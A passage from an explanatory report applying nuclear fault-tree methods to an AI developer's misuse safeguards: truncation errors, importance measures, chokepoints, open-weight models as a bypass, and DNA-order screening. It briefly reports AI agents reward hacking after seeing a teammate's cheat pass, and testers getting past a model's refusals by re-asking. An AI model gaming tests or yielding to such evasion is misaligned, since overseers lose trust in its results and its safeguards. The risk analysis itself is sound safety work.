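Large trees introduce a second source of error. A model of a nuclear plant has too many minimal cut sets for a computer to list, so the software discards every set with a probability below a chosen truncation limit. This makes the total too low unless the double counting offsets the omission.

Choi (2010), in *An Extrapolation Method for Estimating Truncation Errors in PSAs*, estimated both errors for 11 models of Korean nuclear plants. Double counting raised the calculated frequency of core damage by 0.4 to 2.6 percent. Truncation errors ranged from 0.3 to 13 percent. For nine of the models, the two errors were small or nearly cancelled, so the reported frequency was within 1.4 percent of Choi's estimate of the true frequency. For the other two, the reported frequency was only about 90 percent of that estimate.

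Weglian points out that as an analyst lowers the limit and includes more cut sets, the calculated probability eventually exceeds the true value, and the calculation does not show when this happens. A figure that looks right may therefore result from two errors that cancel out.

Under the American standard for nuclear risk assessment, as Choi describes it, analysts choose the limit by lowering it by a factor of ten at a time and watching how the total changes. The changes should shrink, and the last should be less than 5 percent. Analysts must also show that they haven't discarded significant dependencies or important accident sequences. A model that passes can still underestimate the total. In the curve that Choi fits to one plant's results, each tenfold reduction adds about half as much as the one before, so if the last step added 5 percent, all the later steps together would add roughly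 another 5 percent.

In the example tree with its original numbers, a limit of 0.0005 deletes {S, K, R, C, M}, which has a probability of 0.0003. The total falls from 0.001285 to 0.001, or by 22 percent. R, C and M also disappear from every ranking, because they appear in no other minimal cut set. The company would conclude that none of its own safeguards makes a difference. The standard's test would reveal this mistake, since lowering the limit to 0.00005 restores the set and raises the total by 30 percent.

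The test is less reliable when the tree is more detailed. In the version with ten separate causes for each of the company's three safeguard failures, the route through the company's model is split among 1,000 cut sets. If the ten causes of each failure are independent and equally likely, each set has a probability of about 0.0000005. Lowering the limit from 0.0001 to 0.00001 and then to 0.000001 changes nothing, so an analyst might reasonably stop there with all 1,000 sets still missing. Epstein and Rauzy similarly warn that a million discarded sets with a probability of 10^-11 each would together hold ten times as much risk as a thousand retained sets of 10^-9 each.

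Cepin (2005), in *Analysis of truncation limit in probabilistic safety assessment*, likewise concludes that models with more basic events need stricter limits than the guidance of the time recommended. The study also considers how the limit affects regulatory decisions. US regulators use calculated changes in risk to judge whether a plant may alter its equipment, so an alteration that looks acceptable under a loose truncation limit could be unacceptable under a tighter one.

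Even when the total has settled, the importance of a single event may not have. Suppose the company improves its monitoring so that M falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The set {S, K, R, C, M} now has a probability of 0.00003 and contributes only 3 percent of the total, so the 5 percent test would allow discarding it. But if the company then switched off its classifier, the probability of harm would rise by about 25 percent. The truncated tree would show no rise because it no longer contains C.

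Measures that assume an event is certain, such as risk achievement worth, are especially prone to this. A cut set may be negligible only because one of its events is unlikely, and it may no longer be negligible once that event is assumed certain. Weglian advises rerunning the whole calculation with the event's probability set to 1, instead of editing a list of cut sets that the software has already shortened.

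Rerunning a large model for every event takes time. Duflot, Bérenguer and colleagues (2009), in *A min cut-set-wise truncation procedure for importance measures computation*, propose computing all the importance measures from a single list of cut sets. They add a second threshold, based on what they call a cut set's "potential probability", to the usual fixed limit. On a complete model of a French 900-megawatt reactor, the method produced a much shorter list for the same accuracy. It is useful for trees that large, but a company with a few dozen events has a simpler option.

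### Exact calculation

That option is to calculate the probability exactly, without either shortcut or the truncation limit. For the six-event tree, a spreadsheet can add up the probabilities of the nine status vectors that end in harm. For larger trees, the analyst can use a binary decision diagram. Repeating the calculation with each event in turn set to certain or impossible also gives exact importance measures.

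Exact calculation can also work for much larger models. Epstein and Rauzy used binary decision diagrams to solve all 181 accident sequences of a large nuclear event tree, after rewriting the formulas to keep the diagrams manageable. They found that the usual method gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases, though its errors affected the ranking of components less than the frequencies of the sequences. They caution against drawing firm conclusions from one model. A diagram can still exceed a computer's memory if the tree is large and its events recur in many branches.

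The AI examples published so far are far smaller than that. The disinformation tree by Touzet and colleagues and the self-driving example by Gansch and colleagues have few enough events for an ordinary laptop to solve exactly. An AI company with a tree of similar size has no good reason to report approximate figures, particularly if some of its safeguards fail more than one time in ten.

A false assumption of independence can distort the result far more than double counting does, and exact arithmetic does not correct it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 AI agents that could see their teammates' work. When the shared record was empty, 33 percent of agents cheated, compared with 94 percent of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed. Suppose a tree has an AND gate for two agents both cheating, where the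 second sees the first one's accepted work. Assuming independence gives the gate a probability of 0.33 × 0.33, or 11 percent. Using Vaid's 94 percent for the second agent gives 0.33 × 0.94, or 31 percent.

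## What the main importance measures say

An analyst who can calculate the probability of harm can also calculate how much each basic event affects it. In the example tree, the probability of harm is 0.001285 when the classifier's failure probability, C, is 0.1. If the classifier failed every time, the probability of harm would rise to 0.00385. If it never failed, the probability would fall only to 0.001, because some misusers would still have an unprotected model.

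The main importance measures compare three probabilities of the top event in different ways. P is its current probability, P₁ is its probability if a given basic event is certain, and P₀ is its probability if that basic event is impossible. The basic event's own probability is p.

| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance (B) | P₁ − P₀ | Where an equal absolute improvement helps most |
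| Risk achievement worth (RAW) | P₁ / P | The factor by which harm grows if a safeguard fails completely |
| Risk reduction worth (RRW) | P / P₀ | The factor by which harm shrinks if a safeguard becomes perfect |
| Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) | (P − P₀) / P | The share of harm that a perfect safeguard would remove |
| Criticality importance | pB / P | The same share, calculated from B |

For the classifier, B is 0.00285, RAW is 3.0, RRW is 1.285, and FV and criticality importance are both 0.22.

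Rausand warns in *Component Importance* that the literature does not always define these measures consistently. Some authors subtract 1 from RAW, so that an event with no effect scores 0 instead of 1, and others call RAW the risk increase factor. FV has at least two common definitions, which can give very different values when failures are frequent.

### Birnbaum importance

The mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed the oldest of these measures in 1969. It rests on a simple property of trees with independent events, which is that the probability of harm is a weighted average of P₁ and P₀:

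P = p × P₁ + (1 − p) × P₀ = P₀ + pB.

If the other probabilities stay fixed, P is a linear function of p with slope B, so multiplying B by any change in p, large or small, gives the exact change in P. For example, cutting the failure rate of account monitoring from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers the probability of harm by 0.2 × 0.00057 = 0.000114.

Rausand also interprets B as the probability that an event is critical, meaning that, given how the other events turned out, the harm occurs if and only if this event does. The model's failure to refuse is critical if S, K, C and M occur and W doesn't. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.00095, so in about one attempt in a thousand, whether the harm occurs depends only on whether the model refuses. It depends on access to an unprotected model in about one attempt in 51.

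An event's own probability does not affect its Birnbaum importance. When several safeguards must all fail for the top event to occur, the strongest therefore gets the highest score. PTC's *Unequal Event Probabilities*, part of the manual for a commercial reliability program, gives the example of an AND gate whose two inputs have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The rarer event has a Birnbaum importance of 0.2 and the more common one 0.1, so PTC recommends working on the rarer one. In the example tree, the classifier fails least often and likewise scores highest, at three times the score of the refusals and five times that of monitoring.

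This advice is sound only if the same absolute reduction in failure rate is equally difficult for every safeguard. Reducing the monitoring team's failure rate by 0.05 means preventing one failure in ten, which is probably much easier than halving the classifier's failure rate to get the same reduction.

Analysts can also use Birnbaum importance to decide which probabilities to measure more carefully. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates and putting most of the data-gathering effort into the events with the highest B. In the example, an error of 0.01 in W changes the calculated probability of harm by about 0.0002, about 35 times as much as the same error in M. W is also one of the harder numbers to estimate, because it depends on what other developers have released and what misusers are able to run, while a company can test its own refusals and classifier.

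### Achievement, reduction and shares of risk

RAW and RRW come from *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NUREG/CR-3385) on evaluating reactor containment and other safety functions. In the report, RRW helps to choose improvements, and RAW identifies the features that most need maintenance and reliability checks because risk would rise the most without them.

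*Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) applied two importance measures to existing risk analyses of nuclear plants. The scores varied by orders of magnitude, both within a plant and between plants. The systems and human actions that mattered for reducing risk were not necessarily those that mattered for keeping risk under control.

This can happen with a very reliable safeguard. Suppose the example company improves its classifier so that C falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Because the classifier now rarely fails, making it perfect would reduce the remaining probability of harm by only 3 percent. Losing it would multiply that probability by 3.7. The company therefore has little reason to improve the classifier further but a strong reason to make sure it stays switched on.

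Fussell and Vesely, who also devised MOCUS, introduced their measure (FV) in the 1970s. When FV is defined as the share of harm that would disappear if an event never occurred, RRW = 1/(1 − FV), so the two measures always rank events in the same order. FV is easier to read because it stays between 0 and 1. In the example, the RRW of supplier screening is infinite because perfect screening would reduce the probability of harm to zero.

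### How the measures fit together

The straight line P = P₀ + pB connects all of these measures. If the event becomes impossible, p falls to zero and the top event's probability drops by pB. Dividing by P gives

FV = (P − P₀)/P = pB/P.

This is also the formula for criticality importance. Rausand interprets it as the probability, given that the system has failed, that the event occurred and was critical, so repairing that component alone would restore the system.

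For RAW, raise p to 1 instead. The top event's probability grows by (1 − p)B, so

RAW = P₁/P = [P + (1 − p)B]/P = 1 + (1 − p)B/P.

Since B/P equals FV/p, RAW also equals 1 + FV × (1/p − 1). It follows, as Laitonen and Niemelä point out in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, that for an event of known probability, FV determines RAW and vice versa, whatever the tree looks like. Adding RAW to a report that already lists p and FV therefore gives readers no new information.

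The table shows all four measures for the example tree, with its original, invented probabilities.

| Basic event | p | Birnbaum | RAW | FV | RRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: misuser gets an unprotected model | 0.05 | 0.0197 | 15.6 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| K: misuser carries out the remaining work | 0.1 | 0.01285 | 10 | 1 | infinite |
| S: supplier screening fails | 0.2 | 0.00643 | 5 | 1 | infinite |
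| C: classifier fails to block | 0.1 | 0.00285 | 3.0 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| R: model fails to refuse | 0.3 | 0.00095 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| M: monitoring fails to act in time | 0.5 | 0.00057 | 1.2 | 0.22 | 1.3 |

W ranks first by Birnbaum importance and RAW but third by FV. FV and RAW disagree because of the factor 1/p − 1, which is 19 for W, 9 for K and 4 for S. Misusers get an unprotected model in only one attempt in 20, so preventing this entirely would remove less of the harm (77 percent) than perfect supplier screening would. But the probability of W could also rise a lot. If every misuser had an unprotected model, the company's own safeguards would make no difference. Harm would then require only S and K, and its probability would be 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 15.6 times its present value.

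The same disagreement appears in Karanta's *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology*, which analyses the control system of a nuclear reactor in space, also with invented probabilities. High fuel temperature is part of all seven combinations of events that cause the failure, so its FV is 1, compared with 0.92 for the temperature sensor. The sensor ranks first by Birnbaum importance, at 0.0071 compared with 0.0033 for high fuel temperature.

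Karanta's results table also gives RAW as a difference, P₁ − P, rather than a ratio. The values listed are far below 1, which is impossible for a ratio in a system of this kind. According to *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018), the 1983 report defined RAW and RRW both as ratios and as differences, so anyone comparing published tables has to check which definition each one uses.

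### Ties and ceilings

R, C and M all have an FV of 0.22, although their failure rates range from 0.1 to 0.5. The three events feed the same AND gate and appear nowhere else in the tree. Making any one of them impossible closes the route through the company's model but not the route through W, so it reduces the risk by the same amount whichever event is chosen.

The tie also holds for partial improvements if they are proportional, because halving any one of R, C or M halves the product R × C × M. If halving the classifier's failure rate costs as much as halving that of monitoring, the company should be indifferent between the two. FV is a poor guide if the costs differ, or if the company wants to know which safeguard's loss would increase the risk most.

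RAW has a similar limitation with OR gates. If one input to an OR gate is certain, the gate's output is certain too, so inputs that appear nowhere else all get the same RAW. In the example, the gate for useful help has two inputs, W and the joint failure of all three company safeguards. Making either one certain would multiply the probability of harm by 15.6.

Vrbanić and colleagues show that RAW also has an upper limit of 1/p. If a safeguard already fails half the time, failing all the time can at most double the risk, because the current estimate already includes half of that risk. M can therefore never have a RAW above 2, the threshold for significance in some US nuclear guidance. S and K reach their limits of 5 and 10 because the harm cannot happen unless both fail. A low RAW may therefore mean that a safeguard has strong backup or that it already fails often. A company should check the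 failure rate before deciding it can do without the safeguard.

### Two definitions of Fussell-Vesely importance

The FV values in the table are the share of the harm that would disappear if the event were impossible. The older definition of FV is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event occurs, divided by the probability of the top event.

Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024) compare the two measures in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, paper 1369 at the PSAM17 conference on probabilistic safety assessment. They call the cut-set version Fussell-Vesely and the other "fractional contribution". They note that other authors sometimes use the names interchangeably, or use one measure to approximate the other.

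The two definitions agree under the rare-event approximation, because it adds the cut sets' probabilities separately. In an exact calculation, they differ whenever a cut set containing the event can occur together with one that doesn't contain it. Such overlap is rare with the example's original probabilities, so W scores 0.78 by the cut-set definition and 0.77 by the other. The gap is much wider in the previous section's high-probability version of the tree.

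| Basic event | Share in cut sets containing the event | Share removed if the event is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| R, C or M | 0.79 | 0.39 |

In 39 percent of the harms in this version, the misuser has an unprotected model and the company's safeguards would also have failed. The cut-set share counts these harms in the scores for both W and R. The other share leaves them out of both scores, because making W or R alone impossible would not have prevented them.

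Bäckström and colleagues recommend fractional contribution for setting priorities. They argue that analysts want to know how the risk would change if an event's probability doubled or fell to zero, and that only fractional contribution gives the exact answer. In the example, doubling W from 0.5 to 1 raises the probability of harm from 0.01648 to 0.02, an increase of 21 percent, while the cut-set share would suggest 61 percent. The paper comes from the company that sells the risk software RiskSpectrum, but the argument is ordinary algebra and applies to any program. Since AI safeguards can fail often, an AI company should use fractional contribution and say so.

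Some papers use the name FV for a different quantity, the probability that the event occurred given that the top event did, which equals p × RAW. For the refusals in the original tree, it is 0.46, about twice the FV of 0.22, because it also counts attempts that succeeded through an unprotected model when the refusals would have failed too. Someone who reads 0.46 as the share of harm that better refusals could prevent would therefore expect about twice the actual benefit.

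A shared weakness complicates FV further, because the score depends on whether it counts failures caused by that weakness. In the earlier example, where the shared weakness affects 3 percent of attempts, eliminating only the refusals' separate failures removes 18 percent of the harm. Making the refusals perfect, so that they also work when the shared weakness is present, removes 36 percent. Bäckström and colleagues raise the same question about pumps and valves, and say that RiskSpectrum currently calculates the figure for separate failures alone. A company that publishes an importance score for its refusals should state which of the two figures it is reporting.

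### Trees without probabilities

Birnbaum also defined a structural importance for when the analyst has the fault tree but no event probabilities. The analyst sets one event aside, lists every combination of states the other events can take, and calculates the share of combinations in which that event is critical.

In the example, for each event, the other five have 32 possible combinations. S is critical in nine of them, all of which include K. Eight of the nine also include W, and the other includes R, C and M without W. K is also critical in nine combinations, and W in seven. R, C and M are each critical in only one, when S, K and the other two company failures occur and W doesn't. Dividing by 32 gives structural importances of 0.28 for S and K, 0.22 for W, and 0.03 for R, C and M.

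The result is the same as ordinary Birnbaum importance with every probability set to one half. This assumption moves W from first place to third. Misusers then get useful help from some model in 56 percent of attempts instead of about 6 percent, so the outcome depends much more often on the suppliers and the misuser's own abilities.

Karanta says that measures that treat all failure probabilities as equal have the advantage of needing no data but are not informative for decisions. A company might use structural importance while designing safeguards it has not yet tested. Once it has even rough failure rates, ordinary Birnbaum importance is the better choice. Structural importance ranks R, C and M equally, for instance, although testing would soon show that one of them fails much more often than another.

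### Criticisms from nuclear engineers

*Use of Importance Measures in Risk-Informed Regulatory Applications* (Cheok, Parry and Sherry, 1998) describes two problems that still apply. First, the scores of single components have no simple relationship to the score of a group. None of the example company's three safeguards has a RAW above 3.0, yet the three together have a RAW of 15.6. Second, importance calculations usually ignore uncertainty in the probabilities, so a ranking may be less robust than it looks.

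Laitonen and Niemelä add that Cheok and colleagues saw no functional relation between FV and RAW, which seems to conflict with the identity above. Both positions are defensible, because the identity connects the two measures for a single event of known probability. When two events have different probabilities, the one with the higher FV does not necessarily have the higher RAW, as with S and W.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary" in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The committee preferred to evaluate a decision by calculating how much it would change the frequency of core damage or of a large release of radioactivity. It saw importance measures as a tool for cases where this calculation is hard, such as sorting thousands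 of components into those that need special treatment and those that don't. It asked that the experts who make the final classification also see sensitivity analyses and the results of alternative methods.

The committee also warned that an incomplete risk assessment distorts the scores, for example if it covers fires or human performance poorly. The first section gave an example of an incomplete tree, which omits a route that only monitoring can stop. Adding that route lowers the FV of supplier screening from 1 to 0.20 and raises the FV of monitoring from 0.22 to 0.84.

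The Birnbaum importance of supplier screening stays at about 0.0064 because screening prevents nearly as many harms as before, but its FV falls because the total has grown. Monitoring's Birnbaum importance rises from 0.00057 to 0.0106 because monitoring now guards an additional route.

### Pairing Birnbaum importance with failure probability

Laitonen and Niemelä, who worked at Finland's nuclear safety regulator, object to FV and RAW because both divide by the total risk. They illustrate the problem with a water line made up of a pipe, one pump and one valve. The system fails with probability 0.0101, mostly because of the pump. Adding a second pump and valve in parallel reduces this to 0.0000211. The pipe has not changed and its Birnbaum importance stays at 1, but its FV rises from 0.001 to 0.47 and its RAW from 99 to about 47,000. An inspector who looked only at FV and RAW might think something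 had gone wrong with the pipe.

They recommend plotting each event's Birnbaum importance B against its probability p instead. The horizontal position shows how often the component fails, and the vertical position shows how much protection remains if it does. The product pB is the absolute risk that a perfect component would remove, which Rausand calls the improvement potential. Events with equal products lie on the same line on logarithmic axes.

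In the example, R, C and M all have a product of 0.000285, so they tie on the plot as they do under FV, but the plot also shows how they differ. The classifier is strong, and losing it would do the most damage. Monitoring is weak, but the refusals and the classifier back it up. A company might respond by testing its classifier constantly and trying to improve its monitoring.

Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on the event's own probability, which Haugen and Rausand describe in *Importance of Basic Events* as a possible weakness. The plot therefore shows that probability alongside the importance, but it doesn't produce a single ranking, and the positions on it can change. If the classifier fails a tenth as often, the Birnbaum importance of the refusals and of monitoring also falls to a tenth, because far fewer attempts then depend on them. The company therefore has to recalculate the scores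 after every major change.

Vrbanić and colleagues give a reason to keep RAW as well. If a system has a single barrier that fails with probability 0.1, engineers could reduce the system's failure probability to 0.05 by halving the barrier's failure probability or by adding an independent backup that fails half the time. The original barrier's RAW rises from 10 to 20 in the first case and stays at 10 in the second. They interpret the rise as a sign of excessive reliance on one component. For an AI company that keeps improving a single classifier instead of adding an independent safeguard, a rising RAW would be a useful warning, even though the total risk is falling.

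### Choosing a measure for an AI safeguard

The best measure depends on what the company can change and what the change would cost.

| Decision | Measure | Result for the company's own safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen one safeguard, if an equal absolute cut in each failure rate costs the same | Birnbaum | Classifier first |
| Strengthen one safeguard, if halving each failure rate costs the same | FV | All three tie |
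| Compare specific proposals | B × the proposed cut in p | Depends on the proposals |
| Suspend or drop a safeguard | RAW | Monitoring is the least costly to lose |
| Plan safeguards before any testing | Structural importance | All three tie |

PTC's *Reliability Importance Analysis* similarly recommends Birnbaum importance if the same effort would reduce every event's probability by the same absolute amount, and criticality importance if only the frequent failures leave room for improvement. The second condition may well hold for AI safeguards, since monitoring that misses half of all attempts has more obvious faults to fix than a classifier that misses a tenth.

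A company usually has specific proposals to choose from. Rausand's "credible improvement potential" suits this case because it replaces the perfect safeguard with the best one the company could realistically build. Suppose one proposal would cut the classifier's failure rate from 0.1 to 0.05 and another would cut monitoring's from 0.5 to 0.3. The first would lower the probability of harm by 0.00014 and the second by 0.00011. If better staffing could cut monitoring's failure rate to 0.2 instead, the reduction would be 0.00017 and monitoring would rank first.

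*Importance measures in risk-informed decision making* (2011) recommends RAW for components that have failed or that operators plan to take out of service. In the example, switching off the classifier for an upgrade would triple the risk per attempt during the upgrade, while suspending monitoring would raise it by about 22 percent. The RAW of W is also useful to a regulator because it estimates how much the risk would grow if a comparable model without safeguards became available to everyone, which the company cannot prevent.

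The example tree is small enough that the company can calculate the effect of each decision directly, as the advisory committee prefers. Importance scores are still a convenient way to share the results. If the company publishes P, along with p and B for each event, readers can calculate FV, RAW and RRW and choose the measure that fits their decision.

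## Steps that every route to harm must pass

In the example tree, supplier screening (S) and the misuser's remaining work (K) both have an FV of 1, because the harm requires both events. An event that belongs to every minimal cut set, as S and K do, is a chokepoint. Preventing it is enough to prevent the harm, which is why {S} and {K} also appeared among the minimal path sets.

A bottleneck is a step that is hard or costly for the misuser. K is both a chokepoint and a bottleneck, since every route needs it and only one attempt in ten gets past it. Getting a comparable model without safeguards (W) is the hardest step in the tree, with a probability of 0.05, but it isn't a chokepoint, because the company's own model can supply the same help. A step can also be a chokepoint without being a bottleneck. Every misuser in the example needs a computer, but nobody would build a safeguard around that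 step. If 95 percent of misusers have one, adding that event to the tree gives it an FV of 1 and a RAW of only 1.05.

In an exact calculation, an event has an FV of exactly 1 only if it is a chokepoint (assuming no other event in the tree is impossible). Truncating the list of cut sets can make other events look like chokepoints. With the truncation limit of 0.0005 from the earlier example, only {S, K, W} remains, so W appears to be a chokepoint too.

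### A chain of necessary steps

Some harms have only one route. Take a harm that requires n independent steps with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and no alternative to any of them. All n steps together guarantee the harm, and no smaller set does, because a missing step prevents it. The tree therefore has exactly one minimal cut set, and the probability of harm is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

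The importance of any step, with probability p, follows from making it impossible and then certain:

- If the step is impossible, the harm is too. So P₀ = 0 and FV = (P − 0)/P = 1.
- If the step is certain, its factor drops out of the product. So P₁ = P/p and RAW = P₁/P = 1/p.
- Birnbaum importance is P₁ − P₀ = P/p.

The FV result holds even if the steps aren't independent, since it follows from the logic alone. The other two formulas need independence.

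The example tree becomes a chain if we treat everything under its OR gate as one step, "the misuser gets useful help from some model", with a probability of 0.06425.

| Step | Probability | FV | RAW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful help from some model | 0.06425 | 1 | 15.6 | 0.0200 |
| Remaining work (K) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.01285 |
| Supplier screening fails (S) | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 0.00643 |

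FV can't rank the steps of a chain, for the same reason that it gives R, C and M the same score. A regulator could halve the risk by cutting the failure rate of supplier screening from 0.2 to 0.1, or by cutting the rate at which misusers get useful help from 0.064 to 0.032. Both changes prevent the same amount of harm, although the first is about three times as large in absolute terms.

AI assistance raises these probabilities, and how much this can increase the risk differs by step. Making a step easier can multiply the risk by at most that step's RAW, which is 10 for the remaining work but only 5 for supplier screening. A company deciding which dangerous capabilities to test first could start with the least likely step, because that is where AI has the most room to increase the risk. It would also have to ask whether a model could plausibly help with that step, since some steps are unlikely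 for reasons that advice can't change.

Modest help with many steps can matter as much as a breakthrough in one. Five steps that each have a 0.5 probability of success give a risk of 0.03. If AI raises each probability to 0.8, the risk rises more than tenfold, to 0.33. Perfect help with any single step would only double the original risk.

### Looking for a way round

The chain result depends on every step being necessary. We can't confirm this from the tree, since an FV of 1 may only mean that whoever built the tree didn't think of an alternative. One test is to assume the safeguard is perfect, ask people who know the field how the harm could still happen, and add any plausible answer as a new branch.

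Suppose a reviewer finds a way round supplier screening, D, that works in one attempt in ten, independently of everything else. The misuser now needs only S or D to succeed, and the probability of that is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.28.

| | Without the detour | With the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal cut sets | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of harm | 0.001285 | 0.001799 |
| FV of S | 1 | 0.64 |
| RAW of S | 5 | 3.6 |
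| Birnbaum importance of S | 0.00643 | 0.00578 |

The risk rises by 40 percent, and S is no longer a chokepoint. Even perfect screening would now leave a risk of 0.00064, half the original total. S's Birnbaum importance falls by only a tenth, because the detour is closed in nine attempts out of ten, and in those screening matters as much as before. K keeps its FV of 1 and its RAW of 10 because the detour still requires the remaining work.

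A detour matters more when the safeguard it avoids is stronger. The next table compares the original screening, which fails one time in five, with screening that fails one time in fifty.

| Probability of the detour | FV of screening that fails 20% of the time | FV of screening that fails 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

A way around screening that works one time in a hundred accounts for little of the harm when screening is weak, but about a third of the harm that remains once screening is strong. A regulator who has just tightened a safeguard therefore has more reason than before to look for ways around it.

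### Open models as a way round company safeguards

The example tree already contains such a detour, W. If no comparable model without safeguards existed, W would be zero and the other five events would form a chain. The refusals, the classifier and the monitoring would each have an FV of 1, and the probability of harm would be 0.0003. With W at 0.05, each has an FV of 0.22. If W rose to 0.5, each FV would fall to 0.015, and the company's safeguards would make almost no difference to the total probability of harm.

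The real counterpart of W depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the leading open models of mid-2026 hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The higher one comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. A long run cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5.

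A closed model's safeguards mostly don't carry over to an open one. As AISI explains, monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, which the developer gives up by releasing the weights. Refusal training remains, but users can often reverse it. In the example tree, an open model has no C or M, and its R may be close to 1. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

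If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, the safeguards on a new closed model can be a chokepoint for its newest hacking abilities for only about that long. AISI doesn't assume that open models will keep pace, particularly after the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026, and its results cover only hacking. The gap also overstates the protection against a misuser who doesn't need the newest abilities, because an open model may already be good enough for a task that last year's models could do.

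### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Supplier screening has a real counterpart in biology, where some companies that make DNA to order check whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer is legitimate. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA and RNA an "outstanding biotech governance chokepoint". That label fits the definition used here only if every route to a biological attack requires an order that somebody screens.

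Some experts doubt that it does. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that the latest American policy leaves open other ways of making dangerous pathogens, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Gronvall still considers screening necessary, as one measure among many. That view fits the arithmetic above, in which S keeps most of its Birnbaum importance after it stops being a chokepoint.

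The law also leaves gaps. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with a tool that the standards agency NIST has checked. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

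The policy also closes one potential way around screening by requiring benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, to block jobs that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised. But it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and nothing requires suppliers to screen orders from them. A later administration could also revise the policy.

Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January, and the House has its own version, H.R. 10197. Neither had passed by mid-November. That month NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, urged lawmakers to merge the bills and enact the result early in the next Congress. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have similar initiatives. In *Nucleic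 acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

Partial coverage may protect much less than the percentage implies. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent screened and a tenth of those still missed a dangerous order, a misuser who picked a supplier at random would succeed 28 percent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). A misuser who knew which suppliers didn't screen would succeed nearly every time, which is presumably why they also want it to stay hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

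### Forecasts of biological risk

Experts expect screening to help considerably if it is combined with safeguards on AI models. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They asked participants to estimate the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change under various conditions.

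The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems, and to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the influenza scenario, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent if developers kept their best models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures removed about nine-tenths of the increase.

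The chain result helps interpret the fivefold rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. If AI eased only one necessary step and the number of attempts stayed the same, at most one attempt in five could currently pass that step. Otherwise, even guaranteed success at that step would raise the risk less than fivefold. The experts may instead have expected more people to try, or AI to help at several steps. The forecasts don't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different safeguards.

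The 0.4 percent forecast assumes closed models, so it fails the bypass test if open models can do the same work. AISI's measurements cover hacking rather than biology, but they give some reason to doubt that assumption.

Most of the study's participants expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, but the institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, shortly after the survey. Taken literally, the median expert's answers now imply a risk of 1.5 percent instead of 0.3 percent, though some experts might decide that a test AI passed so early is weaker evidence about real attacks than they had thought.

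### Where cyberattacks cost the most

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for bottlenecks in cyberattacks by estimating costs. They analysed more than 12,000 real instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, and selected seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware. They used a standard model that divides an attack into seven phases.

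They then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the working days and money that a Google specialist of median skill would need for each phase without AI. Where only one expert had covered an attack, a second reviewed the estimate. The researchers converted working time to dollars at $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources.

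| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
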